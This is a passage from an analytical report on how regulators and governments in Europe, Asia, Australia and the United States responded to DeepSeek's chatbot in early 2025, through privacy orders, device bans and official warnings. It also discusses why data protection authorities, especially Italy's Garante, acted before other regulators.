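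Consumer and campaign groups started much of this activity. The Belgian consumer organisation Testachats complained on 29 January. Christakis and Raj mention reports that the Belgian authority opened a formal investigation the next day, but on 3 February its spokesperson would confirm only that it had a complaint, according to The Star's *Complaint about DeepSeek filed with Belgian privacy watchdog* (2025). Consumer groups in Portugal and Spain filed complaints within days. In Greece, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked for an investigation on 30 January and learned a week later that one was already under way, according to the group's *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority Investigates DeepSeek* (2025).

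The Irish inquiry began with a letter much like the Garante's. According to Irish Legal News' *DeepSeek now in sights of EU data protection watchdogs*, Ireland's regulator said it had asked about people in Ireland, so it was not claiming to act for the rest of the EU, although it was already the lead authority for OpenAI.

After announcing an investigation of DeepSeek, the Dutch authority described a wider study of how apps send personal data to China, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek*. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also warned that someone who types a colleague's or a patient's details into the chatbot may be breaking the law themselves, a problem the Garante's order did not address.

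Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, gave the most sweeping advice. In *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025), it told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online version and to prefer tools that comply with European rules. It also advised against installing the model on any computer system, which an order against DeepSeek's hosted service could not prevent. The CNPD cited risks of data leaks and misuse but did not explain how a local copy would cause them. Software that comes with a model can be unsafe, so the advice had some basis, but the CNPD presented no evidence of a fault in DeepSeek's files.

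The CNPD also described the model as not designed for European consumers, which is close to what DeepSeek had told the Garante and is in tension with the Italian order. If a court took the description literally, it would weaken the case that DeepSeek was offering a service in the EU. The CNPD itself worried that, without a representative in the EU, DeepSeek might not cooperate with regulators, and people would find it difficult or impossible to have their data corrected or deleted.

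Poland's authority, UODO, pointed out in *The Personal Data Protection Office recommends caution when using DeepSeek* (2025) that the European Commission has never recognised China's data protection as adequate, and that the Chinese government has extensive powers to obtain personal data. Lithuania's authority, VDAI, was more tentative. In *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app* (2025), it called DeepSeek's compliance with the GDPR "not entirely clear" and promised more information after the EDPB met on 11 February.

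The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, moved more slowly on at least one point. In response to a freedom of information request made on 31 January, its regulator said it had not contacted DeepSeek by that date about the legal basis for training or about risk assessments (ICO, 2025).

### A wider task force

The EU's authorities first discussed DeepSeek together at the EDPB's monthly meeting on 11 February. The Italian members reported on their order, and others described their own responses. One authority argued that developing AI is in principle compatible with the GDPR, and another mentioned complaints by the campaign group noyb about companies sending data to China, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025).

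The members decided to widen the 2023 ChatGPT task force to cover enforcement against AI companies generally, and to coordinate their work on DeepSeek through it. They also agreed to set up a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive cases. The announcement by the EDPB (2025) the next day did not name DeepSeek, but a spokesperson told Reuters that several authorities had already begun to act against the company and that more might follow, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

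On 13 March the members agreed that the group would become the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force and concentrate on companies with no establishment in the EU, because the one-stop shop already covered the rest. That focus included DeepSeek and any other foreign company whose chatbot became popular before it opened a European office. The task force let regulators share information, but each kept its own powers and none gained the right to act for the others.

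Each authority would choose at most two people for the quick response team, and the team's members would contact one another when something urgent came up. The team would not do the substantive work on a case, and national regulators would not have to pause their own procedures to consult it. Most members wanted to use a messaging app, but they first needed an assessment by a data protection officer, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025). The members agreed to try the arrangement for six months.

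## Early 2025: device bans and official warnings

The US Navy acted against DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, six days before Italy's Garante did. According to Christakis and Raj, the Navy told its personnel in a memo not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity" because of security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. The app did not top Apple's chart until two days later, so the Navy seems to have reacted more to the model's origin than to its number of users.

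Fortune (2025) nevertheless described Italy as the first government outside Asia to take action, and misdated its order to 28 January, the day the Garante sent its questions. Italy was first only in issuing an order that bound DeepSeek itself. Most governments that restricted DeepSeek over the next three weeks followed the Navy in adopting device bans for their own staff. Some officials also issued non-binding warnings to the public.

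### Washington and Delhi

The Navy's memo went further than an ordinary device ban. It banned using DeepSeek for "any work-related tasks or personal use". Christakis and Raj take this to mean personal use connected with work, but the wording seems broad enough to include a sailor asking DeepSeek for a recipe at home on a private phone. A military employer can give such orders, but a civilian agency would find it much harder to control what its staff do at home.

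The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's computer networks, blocked DeepSeek's websites on the department's unclassified network from 28 January, after its staff had used the chatbot for about two days. On 30 January the office that manages the House of Representatives told congressional staff that DeepSeek was "currently unauthorized for official House use" and warned that attackers were using the app to spread malware. NASA blocked DeepSeek a day later, forbidding staff to upload agency data to it or reach it through NASA's network.

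These bodies acted separately, and none could bind the whole federal government. On 7 February two members of the House intelligence committee, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would require every federal agency to remove the app. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026.

India's first response was a circular from the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure on 29 January. It warned that AI tools on office computers "pose risks for confidentiality of Govt. data and documents" and gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. India was unusual in treating the American and Chinese chatbots alike. The department was worried about officials pasting documents into any outside service, whichever country it came from.

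The circular is better understood as one ministry's instruction to its own staff than as a binding instruction for India's whole bureaucracy, as Christakis and Raj describe it. The department "advised" staff to strictly avoid the tools, which is firm advice but not quite an order. Reuters also could not immediately confirm that any other ministry had issued a similar directive, according to a report carried by The Express Tribune.

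India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was friendlier to DeepSeek, saying that India could host its open model on Indian servers after security checks. On 19 February two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court to ban DeepSeek throughout India, arguing that it broke data privacy law and threatened national security. The court had not ordered a ban by October 2025, when it asked the government how it planned to address the risks. India had passed a data protection law in 2023 but had not yet brought its main duties into force, so no regulator there could have done what the Garante did.

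### Taiwan's warning and the rule behind it

Taiwanese officials changed how they described their DeepSeek ban, so it is difficult to tell what was binding. On 31 January the Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a "special warning" advising government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to restrict DeepSeek. The notice's English version has a stronger title, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced after a cabinet meeting that no government agency could use DeepSeek. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) presented this as tougher than the ministry's language.

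Most of the legal force came from principles that Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, had issued in April 2019 to restrict products that endanger national cyber security. 黃 (2019) explained in *政院公布危害資通安全產品使用原則* that the principles were an administrative order under the Cyber Security Management Act. Agencies could not buy or use a dangerous product unless they needed it for their work, had no alternative and obtained approval. Officials who violated the principles faced disciplinary action.

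In its January notice, the ministry classified DeepSeek as a risk to national cyber security, which brought the chatbot under the 2019 principles even though the ministry also used softer language. The ban on its use by public bodies therefore seems to have been binding from 31 January, and the premier's announcement added more political weight than legal force.

The principles covered central and local government, public schools and state-owned enterprises. Ministries also had to ensure that critical infrastructure operators and government-funded foundations in their fields complied. Private companies and consumers could still use DeepSeek. A cabinet spokesperson had stressed that limit in 2019, and had said the principles did not name China because a dangerous product could come from elsewhere and a list of countries might leave one out.

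The ministry said it banned DeepSeek because it was a Chinese product that sent data across borders and might leak it. Separate guidelines already forbade officials to enter confidential information or personal data into any generative AI, so the new ban mostly affected harmless uses, such as tidying up a public speech, and officials who ignored the guidelines.

Cho gave broader reasons, according to the Taipei Times (2025), including possible copyright breaches in how DeepSeek gathered its data, ideological censorship, and bias in its training. Censorship and bias concern what the model says, which the Garante's order against DeepSeek did not mention. A government can consider a chatbot's political slant when deciding which tools its officials may use, without having to find that the slant breaks any law.

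Lee Yen-hsiu, a legislator from the opposition Chinese Nationalist Party, complained that the ministry had not explained the ban properly. She also questioned whether the 2019 principles were a suitable basis for it, because they were so broad that they could hold back academic research and students' learning. The government did allow public universities and research institutions to use DeepSeek if they obtained approval. Wu Cheng-wen, who headed the science council, recommended downloading the model onto computers that held no personal data, although a downloaded copy would still have any bias in the model. TVBS News' *Premier Cho cites security risks in AI service ban* (2025) adds that Wu wanted the computers to be single, offline machines.

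Taiwan later gave the restriction a firmer legal basis. In August 2025 its legislature amended the Cyber Security Management Act, and the amended act, the Government of Taiwan's *資通安全管理法* (2025), took effect on 1 December. Article 11 bars government agencies from downloading, installing or using products that endanger national cyber security, with a similar exception for unavoidable needs. Article 27 lets ministries restrict or ban the same products at critical infrastructure operators and other designated bodies. Article 28 provides for disciplining staff who disobey. The act's definition of "government agency" excludes military and intelligence bodies.

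Kuo and Liu (2025), in *Amended cyber security law tightens supervision, raises breach fines*, described dangerous products as those supplied by "enemy forces" or groups they control. But the act's definition names no enemy or country. It covers any system, service or product that the Ministry of Digital Affairs finds to be a direct or indirect risk to national cyber security, with effects on government or social stability. The ministry can therefore add a new AI release to its list without new legislation.

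The ban also spread beyond the civil service. In May 2025 the Taiwan Intellectual Property Office's *契約附記條款特別聲明* (2025), a set of standard contract terms, barred contractors who deliver written work from using Chinese-brand technology on the job and gave DeepSeek as an example. A research firm under such a contract could still use the chatbot for other clients. In February 2026 the university YunTech's list of banned products, *公務機關環境禁用危害國家資通安全產品* (2026), still included DeepSeek, along with Huawei phones, DJI drones and Lenovo computers.

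### Japan informs its users

On 1 February Japan's digital minister, Masaaki Taira, told an audience in Okinawa that public officials should avoid DeepSeek, or at least be careful with it, until concerns about data protection were settled. He said the data protection authority, the PPC, should respond "if necessary" to protect ordinary users. He planned to alert ministries through the government's cybersecurity centre, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*.

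The PPC responded two days later, on 3 February, with a short public notice. It pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy, unlike those of other services in Japan, was available only in Chinese and English. It also explained that, according to the policy, DeepSeek stores the data it collects, including personal information, on servers in China, and that Chinese law applies to this data. MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025) adds that the applicable laws include those on cybersecurity and intelligence.

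The PPC's notice did not accuse DeepSeek of breaking Japanese law or require it to change anything. In June 2023 the PPC had told OpenAI to explain in Japanese how it used personal data. This time the regulator gave part of the explanation itself, which was much quicker than making a company in Hangzhou write one. Users could act on the notice at once, but it helped only those who read it.

Some Japanese politicians objected to what DeepSeek's chatbot said about disputed territory. On 31 January Itsunori Onodera, the policy chief of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, complained that it described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory. ChatGPT, asked the same question, answered that they could be considered Japanese. Onodera wanted people to stop downloading DeepSeek, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed that Japan needed trustworthy AI. The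 PPC dealt only with where users' data went, because an answer about disputed islands involves no personal data.

On 6 February, a secretariat linked to the Digital Agency sent ministries the instruction Taira had promised, a notice about using DeepSeek and other generative AI for official business. Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* translates the document type as an "office communication", which Japanese ministries generally use for guidance. Christakis and Raj, citing the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, write that the government "restricted" ministries from using the chatbot because of how it handled personal data. Both descriptions may be fair, because Japanese officials usually follow such guidance, but the notice was not a legal ban like Taiwan's. Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank also stopped their employees from using DeepSeek.

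### Australia's Direction 001-2025

Australia issued the most formal of the early device bans. On 4 February Stephanie Foster, the secretary (the most senior official) of the Department of Home Affairs, signed Direction 001-2025. It ordered government bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products and to remove any copies they found. Christakis and Raj date the direction to 25 February, but the department's official list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, gives 4 February, and Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025) reported the order on 5 February.

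Foster issued the direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's rules for protecting its people, information and premises. The secretary may issue a direction after considering advice from the government's technical security agencies, and the head of each body the framework covers must follow it. The direction applied to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. It did not bind private individuals or corporate bodies such as the ABC, the public broadcaster.

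Foster wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, the reasons were that the app collected extensive data and exposed it to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. This meant that the Chinese state might order DeepSeek to hand over what Australian officials had typed, without going through a court. The Polish data protection authority raised a similar concern three days later, but Foster did not have to show that DeepSeek had broken a law or that China had ever made such a request.

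Shortly before the ban, the Australian security company CyberCX advised government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to consider restricting the app. The company considered it "almost certain" that DeepSeek, its models and its users' data were under the direction and control of the Chinese government. That judgement concerned what Chinese law and politics would allow, and was not evidence that Chinese officials had looked at users' chats.

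Australia's DeepSeek ban had narrower exceptions than its 2023 TikTok ban. An agency's chief security officer could approve TikTok for a legitimate business reason, but only agencies with national security or regulatory work, such as law enforcement, could ask for a DeepSeek exemption. Andrew Charlton, the government's cybersecurity envoy, confirmed the next day that the ban did not affect private phones. Sussan Ley, the deputy leader of the opposition, suggested that people consider removing the app from their own devices. Three large phone companies, Telstra, Optus and TPG Telecom, announced similar bans on their work devices.

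The direction was still on the department's list in 2026, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists no revocation date. In October 2025 Home Affairs also issued a general direction requiring government bodies to follow a common technology standard for products, applications and web services.

Australia's states control their own devices and networks, so the federal direction did not bind them. New South Wales had already blocked DeepSeek on government devices in the last days of January. The others followed the federal wording closely, although they gave it different degrees of force:

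| State | Measure | How it differed from the federal direction |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia | Ruling in force from 5 February | Also told staff not to use DeepSeek for any government work |
| Tasmania | Premier's direction of 11 February | Rested on the state's own version of the PSPF |
| Western Australia | Direction to state bodies | Required a report on compliance by 19 February |
| Victoria | Guideline for public bodies | Let a body depart from it by giving written reasons |
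| Queensland | Policy issued in February | Gave way within the month to a general policy on restricted applications |

Victoria set unusually detailed conditions for exemptions. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* requires a police force or regulator that needs DeepSeek to put it on a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address, and keep the device away from sensitive conversations in case the app is watching or listening. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) encouraged but did not require local councils to follow its rules.

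Unlike most early measures, the South Australian Government (2025) rules and the Victorian guideline also dealt with open weights. Both exempted open-source language models that run locally on a government system, provided that "the entire codebase is available for inspection" and the agency takes suitable precautions. A local copy sends nothing to China, so it avoids the risk that Foster had described. But the codebase condition is hard to apply, because R1's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and inspecting the software that runs them reveals little about how the model will behave.

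Some American officials took the opposite view. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons and national laboratories, told the institutions it funds to examine AI platforms with "heightened scrutiny". In August 2025 the University of Idaho interpreted this as a ban on DeepSeek, including its downloadable open-weight models, on all devices owned by the department. Such a ban implies that the model itself, as well as the server behind it, may be unsafe, for example because the model writes insecure code. Luxembourg's data protection authority had given similar advice in February.

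### South Korea's ministries and its spy agency

South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January, but ministries were the first to block it. According to Mobile World Live, the ministries of industry, foreign affairs and defence cut off access to DeepSeek on their internal networks in the first week of February, after the government sent advice to ministries and agencies. By 6 February the environment ministry had registered DeepSeek as a harmful website and blocked it. *Ministries restrict DeepSeek's AI service usage over privacy and data protection concerns* (Seong, Gu et al., 2025) reported that the ministry for gender equality had decided to restrict it too and that the education ministry had sent advice to universities. The interior ministry also blocked access.

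The blocks bound ministry staff at work. Samsung, LG and other large companies made similar rules for their employees.

On 7 February the PIPC advised the public to be cautious with DeepSeek, citing continuing security concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns* (2025). Like the notice in Japan, the advice was not binding. South Korea has an active and well-equipped privacy regulator, but other parts of the government were already blocking the service while the PIPC was still asking questions. Ministries could block DeepSeek by changing their own firewalls, while the PIPC needed answers before it could act against DeepSeek.

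South Korea's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, published a harsher assessment on 9 February. It said DeepSeek collected too much personal information, trained its model on everything users typed, shared user data with advertisers without limits, and stored the data abroad. It added that, unlike other generative AI services, DeepSeek collected users' typing patterns and could send chat records to servers owned by Chinese companies, including one called volceapplog.com.

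These claims varied in strength. Training on what users typed did not distinguish DeepSeek from its rivals, since OpenAI did the same in 2023 until the Garante made it offer an opt-out. The claim about chat records was more specific, and the PIPC's inspection later supported it by finding that DeepSeek had sent users' questions to a Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The claim about typing patterns was weaker. DeepSeek's privacy policy listed them, but the company told the PIPC that it had written that passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. The agency's statement informed the public and other officials but did not order anyone to act.

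### American states and their technical evidence

Texas was among the first American states to act against DeepSeek. Governor Greg Abbott banned it from state government devices, citing data collection and the danger of infiltration by the Chinese Communist Party, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). At least nine other states had restricted it by early April. Governors and state technology officials issued most of these bans, but Kansas passed a law. Arkansas and Tennessee banned other Chinese apps at the same time.

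Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin's Executive Order 46, signed on 11 February, bans the use of DeepSeek on any state-owned device or wireless network. It covers state agencies, boards, commissions and public universities. Unlike most device bans, it also affects some members of the public, because the network rule applies to, for example, a student who opens the app on a private phone over a public university's Wi-Fi.

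Youngkin relied on security research for two technical claims. One was that DeepSeek's app contained code "capable of transmitting user login information to China Mobile", a state-owned phone company that the United States has barred from its market. Such code is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that the app sent login details. The other claim was that the app turned off encryption on some Apple devices. This is an ordinary security fault that an independent researcher can check. It would matter to any user, because someone on the same network could read any data the phone sent unencrypted.

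The encryption claim, if right, would have strengthened the Garante's finding on security, but Youngkin published it 12 days after the Italian order. Virginia used the evidence only to protect the state's own equipment. Residents who read Virginia's order learned of a possible fault in the app but could still download it, and DeepSeek had no duty to the state to fix the fault.

Oregon's technology officials followed on 12 February, objecting to the collection of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify a person by the way they type. Oregon and the South Korean spy agency relied on the same part of DeepSeek's policy, and DeepSeek's later denial weakens both arguments.

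Governments elsewhere gave similar reasons but used different powers. On 7 February Canada's chief information officer recommended that federal departments restrict DeepSeek because of serious privacy concerns, and the agency that runs computer systems for 43 departments removed access from the mobile devices it managed. Belgium and the Netherlands banned the app for civil servants. Britain's cyber security centre left the public to make a "personal choice" and warned that their data would go to China. Later in 2025 the Czech cyber security agency issued a formal warning, which under Czech law obliges operators of critical infrastructure, including private ones, to assess the risk and take countermeasures.

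### The first responses compared

Among the measures below, only the Garante's order imposed a legal duty on DeepSeek. The South Korean download pause in February also limited public access to the app, but DeepSeek agreed to it at the PIPC's request. Agencies rarely announce changes to their internal network rules, so the current status of several device bans is unclear.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Law or power | Who had to obey | What stopped | Latest known status |
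|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Authority over its personnel | Navy personnel | Any use of DeepSeek's models | Unclear |
| 28 January | US Defense Information Systems Agency | Control of Pentagon networks | Pentagon staff | Access on the unclassified network | Unclear |
| 29 January | India's Department of Expenditure | Internal circular | Finance ministry staff, as firm advice | AI tools on office devices, including ChatGPT | Unclear |
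| 30 January | Italy's Garante | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | DeepSeek's Hangzhou and Beijing companies | Use of the personal data of people in Italy | In force in January 2026 |
| 31 January and 3 February | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then the premier | 2019 principles under the Cyber Security Management Act | Government agencies, public schools and state-owned enterprises | Use in public bodies, with exceptions for research | In statute since 1 December 2025 |
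| 3 February | Japan's PPC | Public notice | Nobody | Nothing | Never binding |
| 4 February | Australian Department of Home Affairs | Protective Security Policy Framework | Non-corporate federal bodies | Access, use and installation on government systems | Still listed in 2026 |
| First week of February | South Korean ministries | Control of their own networks | Ministry staff | Access on internal networks | Unclear |
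| 6 February | Secretariat linked to Japan's Digital Agency | Office communication | Ministries, as guidance | Some official use | Unclear |
| 11 February | Governor of Virginia | Executive Order 46 | State bodies and public universities | Use on state devices and wireless networks | Unclear |
| 15 February | South Korea's PIPC | Request during an inspection under the Personal Information Protection Act | Nobody, but DeepSeek agreed | New downloads | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |

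## Why privacy regulators moved first

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first authority to act on DeepSeek for the general public, with an order on 30 January 2025 that bound the company itself. By then, the US Navy and the Pentagon's network agency had stopped their staff from using the chatbot, and India's finance ministry had advised its staff to avoid it.

Privacy regulators did not act first in every country. Taiwan's digital ministry and Australia's home affairs department issued the first binding measures against DeepSeek in those countries, and no privacy regulator in either ordered it to stop serving the public. In South Korea, too, ministries acted before the privacy regulator, the PIPC. The 2023 response to ChatGPT is a better example of a privacy regulator moving first, since an order from Italy's regulator, the Garante, kept it out of the country for four weeks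 while other European authorities only investigated.

The record therefore raises the questions of why the public's first protection came from privacy law and why, among many privacy regulators with similar powers, only the Garante used its strongest power in those first weeks.

### A law that already applied

Most countries already had a data protection law when DeepSeek's app became popular. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). About five more countries have passed one each year since 2020. In October 2023, 15 months before DeepSeek topped Apple's chart, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution stating that existing privacy laws apply to generative AI (IAPP, *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI*).

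Places without a working law or regulator offer a rough test of this explanation. The United States has no federal privacy law and no federal data protection regulator, as Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes* points out. India had passed a data protection law, but its main duties were not yet in force. Taiwan had a data protection act but was still setting up an independent authority to enforce it. Officials in all three restricted or discouraged the use of DeepSeek on government equipment, but none restricted public access to it.

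Australia had a privacy act that can cover foreign companies and a regulator to enforce it, yet its government went no further than a device ban. Having such a law in force seems to have been necessary for a public order, but it was clearly not enough.

Data protection law also covers almost any new online service, because almost all of them handle personal data. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) showed how far the EU's definition of personal data can stretch. Guidance from European regulators splits the definition into four parts: "information", "relating to", "an identified or identifiable" and "natural person". Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, and those means improve with technology. Data that is anonymous when a company collects it can therefore become personal later.

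The words "relating to" are just as flexible. Information can relate to a person through the purpose of its use or its effect on them, even if its content is about something else. Purtova argued that in a city full of sensors, information about the weather or waste water could plausibly count as personal data. She supported broad protection but warned that the GDPR's demanding duties would become "impossible to maintain" if they applied to everything. A later commentary, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023), replied that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless.

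A chatbot user's email address, phone details and typed questions are personal data on any sensible reading. The breadth of the legal definition of personal data mattered more in 2023, when it let Italy's Garante raise concerns about the data of people who had never used ChatGPT but appeared in its training text. It also let the regulator act without first arguing about what kind of product a chatbot is, a question that arises under laws on platforms, search engines or consumer goods.

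In October 2026, EU member states agreed to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data in their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to the EU's digital laws, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The GDPR also helped privacy regulators move first because it covers companies with no European office. According to Christakis and Raj, every European authority that considered DeepSeek's claim to be outside the law rejected it. Because DeepSeek had no European office, each national authority was also free to act alone. The pattern of a single regulator blocking a popular chatbot within days therefore depends on the company not yet having an office in Europe.

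### Evidence that anyone could read

Privacy policies are public, so a regulator that wants to act within days can use them as evidence. On 28 January the Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers, the international group it belongs to, published an analysis of DeepSeek's policies. They sent it to the Garante the same day and asked for a temporary restriction on the service, according to Euroconsumers' *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025). Several of their objections concerned details the policy omitted or left vague, such as how long DeepSeek kept data, whether it used the data to profile people, and how it handled information about children.

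The Garante also wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January, so it had probably begun drafting its questions before the complaint arrived. But two days later the Garante imposed much the same restriction the consumer groups had requested. Hersey (2025), a reporter at MLex, wrote on the day of the letter that European regulators had similar concerns, namely that DeepSeek would store users' data in China indefinitely and that its documents mentioned neither European data protection law nor a legal ground for using the data.

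Regulators depend on outsiders partly because they lack money. Andrews reported that Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expected regulators to rely on consumer groups and the media because there were so many AI products and data protection authorities had limited resources. This fits Purtova's warning about a law with too much to cover. A complaint based on a published document suits an overstretched authority because its staff can check each point against the document.

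A privacy policy can also be wrong about what a company does. DeepSeek's policy said the company collected typing patterns, which it later denied ever doing. Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the version of the policy in force at the European launch did not mention where DeepSeek kept data. This is probably mistaken, because the Garante cited the policy as its source for storage in China, and Japan's PPC read it the same way a few days later.

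Privacy regulators moved first partly because evidence was easy to get, but also because they had a law they could apply. Evidence about the model's behaviour was easy to get too. In the same week as the Italian order, the security company Kela published tests in which the chatbot gave instructions for bombs and toxins. But no regulator had a law in force that clearly made the chatbot's maker answerable for such replies, whereas a gap in a privacy policy was plainly unlawful and the Garante could order a remedy at once.

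### Independence, practice and ambition

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence from government. The four members of the Garante's board therefore needed no minister's approval to adopt the DeepSeek order, which they did "as a matter of urgency". They could restrict a popular service without the government first agreeing that the restriction was worth the economic or diplomatic consequences. Independence did not make them unusually fast, since ministers and officials in Taiwan and Australia also acted within about a week of DeepSeek's rise.

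The ChatGPT case shows that this independence was real. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, publicly called the 2023 block excessive, but it stayed in place until OpenAI met the Garante's conditions. Critics see a drawback in giving regulators this freedom. *AI at risk in the EU* argues that the main difficulty for European AI is how authorities implement laws such as the GDPR, and that implementation that does not favour innovation makes it very hard to develop the technology in Europe.

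Earlier cases also gave regulators practice. In February 2023, before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, an American AI companion app, because of risks to children. Forrester's *Oops! It Did It Again*, a consultancy's comment on the DeepSeek letter, observes that the Garante asked DeepSeek the same questions it had asked OpenAI. Christakis and Raj also credit the ChatGPT case with giving regulators a legal framework and experience in using it.

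The dates are consistent with practice having made the Garante faster. The Garante restricted ChatGPT 120 days after its release, and DeepSeek about 20 days after its app came out. But practice does not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek's app reached a mass audience much faster, and the company refused to accept that the law applied, which gave the Garante less reason to wait. Data protection authorities in Spain, Poland and France had also investigated ChatGPT, but none of them blocked DeepSeek.

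Some lawyers suspect that privacy regulators also acted out of self-interest. *Missed opportunity*, a commentary on German guidance by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes them as trying to keep their leading role in AI regulation. They were de facto AI regulators because the EU's AI Act did not yet apply, and several wanted to enforce the act once it did. In May 2024 the German authorities published a paper arguing that they should have that job. The EDPB took a similar position for the whole EU that July.

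The desire for a new role may have encouraged regulators to take an interest in AI, but it does not predict which of them moved first. The German authorities had lobbied for such a role and so had good reason to be seen acting, yet they were slower than the Garante. They began a coordinated investigation of DeepSeek only on 14 February and did not block the service.

The other EU authorities could rely on the same law, published policy and guarantee of independence, so these explain why a privacy regulator could act first, but not why it was the Italian one. The reason seems to be the Garante's own habits. Forrester called its "first-mover style" a staple, and by January 2025 the Garante had twice used emergency restrictions on chatbots, one of which had produced results within a month.

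### What other laws offered in January 2025

The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and the first took effect three days after the Italian order. They banned a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and required organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. Neither rule was suited to a general chatbot with a poor privacy policy.

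The duties most relevant to DeepSeek came later. According to Romano, the duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025, and transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, from 2 August 2026. As adopted, the act also gave the makers of models already on the market, such as R1, until August 2027 to comply with the general-purpose rules.

The AI Act gives the supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission, whose enforcement powers began only in August 2026. It is therefore doubtful that the Garante would have demanded additional safeguards if the act had been fully applicable, though Romano thinks that a reasonable assumption. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that features of DeepSeek's models probably conflicted with both the GDPR and the AI Act, but only the GDPR could support an order that week.

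Four governments in Asia and the Pacific were at different stages, and none had an AI law it could enforce against a chatbot:

| Place | AI legislation on 30 January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A framework act, promulgated on 21 January 2025, with a year's delay before it applied | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Japan | No AI act, only voluntary guidelines for business | Parliament passed an act in May 2025 to promote AI, with no penalties |
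| Taiwan | A draft basic act, published for comment in July 2024 | The legislature passed a basic act in December 2025 |
| Australia | Proposals from September 2024 for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI | In December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws |

South Korea came closest to having an AI law in place, since it promulgated its AI framework act the day after DeepSeek released R1. Its privacy regulator, the PIPC, still had to work entirely under the data protection law.

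Online safety laws were a poor fit for sudden AI releases. The EU's Digital Services Act mainly covers services that carry or store content supplied by their users, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. The act also lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, but the platform decides what to do. When Berlin's data protection authority sent such notices about DeepSeek to Apple and Google in June 2025, both companies kept the app in their stores, according to Christakis and Raj. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act's first duties to deal with illegal content took effect only in March 2025.

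Consumer law was more promising, because it already prohibited misleading commercial practices and applied to foreign sellers. Italy's consumer authority used it to investigate whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers, but it opened the case in June 2025, more than four months after the Garante's order. A consumer authority has to show that a practice is likely to mislead people or affect their choices, which takes longer than showing that a company has no EU representative.

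Product liability law offered compensation to people harmed by defective products, but it was unclear whether the EU's 1985 directive covered software. A new directive explicitly covers software and AI, but only for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The EU's product safety rules let authorities withdraw dangerous goods, and a revised version had applied since December 2024. No authority had tested those rules on a general chatbot, and they were not written mainly to address data collection.

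Few other regulators were therefore in a position to act. If the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models and the Commission's powers to enforce them had both been in force in January 2025, the Commission might have been the obvious body to respond. It would still have needed to examine a model's documentation, which a company in Hangzhou could have been slow to supply.

### The charge that privacy was a cover

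Rivalry with China can also explain DeepSeek's treatment, with privacy as the respectable reason for it. There is real evidence for this. DeepSeek had been publishing models since 2023, but regulators became interested only the week its success cut Nvidia's value by $589 billion. Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors of the American bill against DeepSeek, called the app "a five-alarm national security fire" and said that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data.

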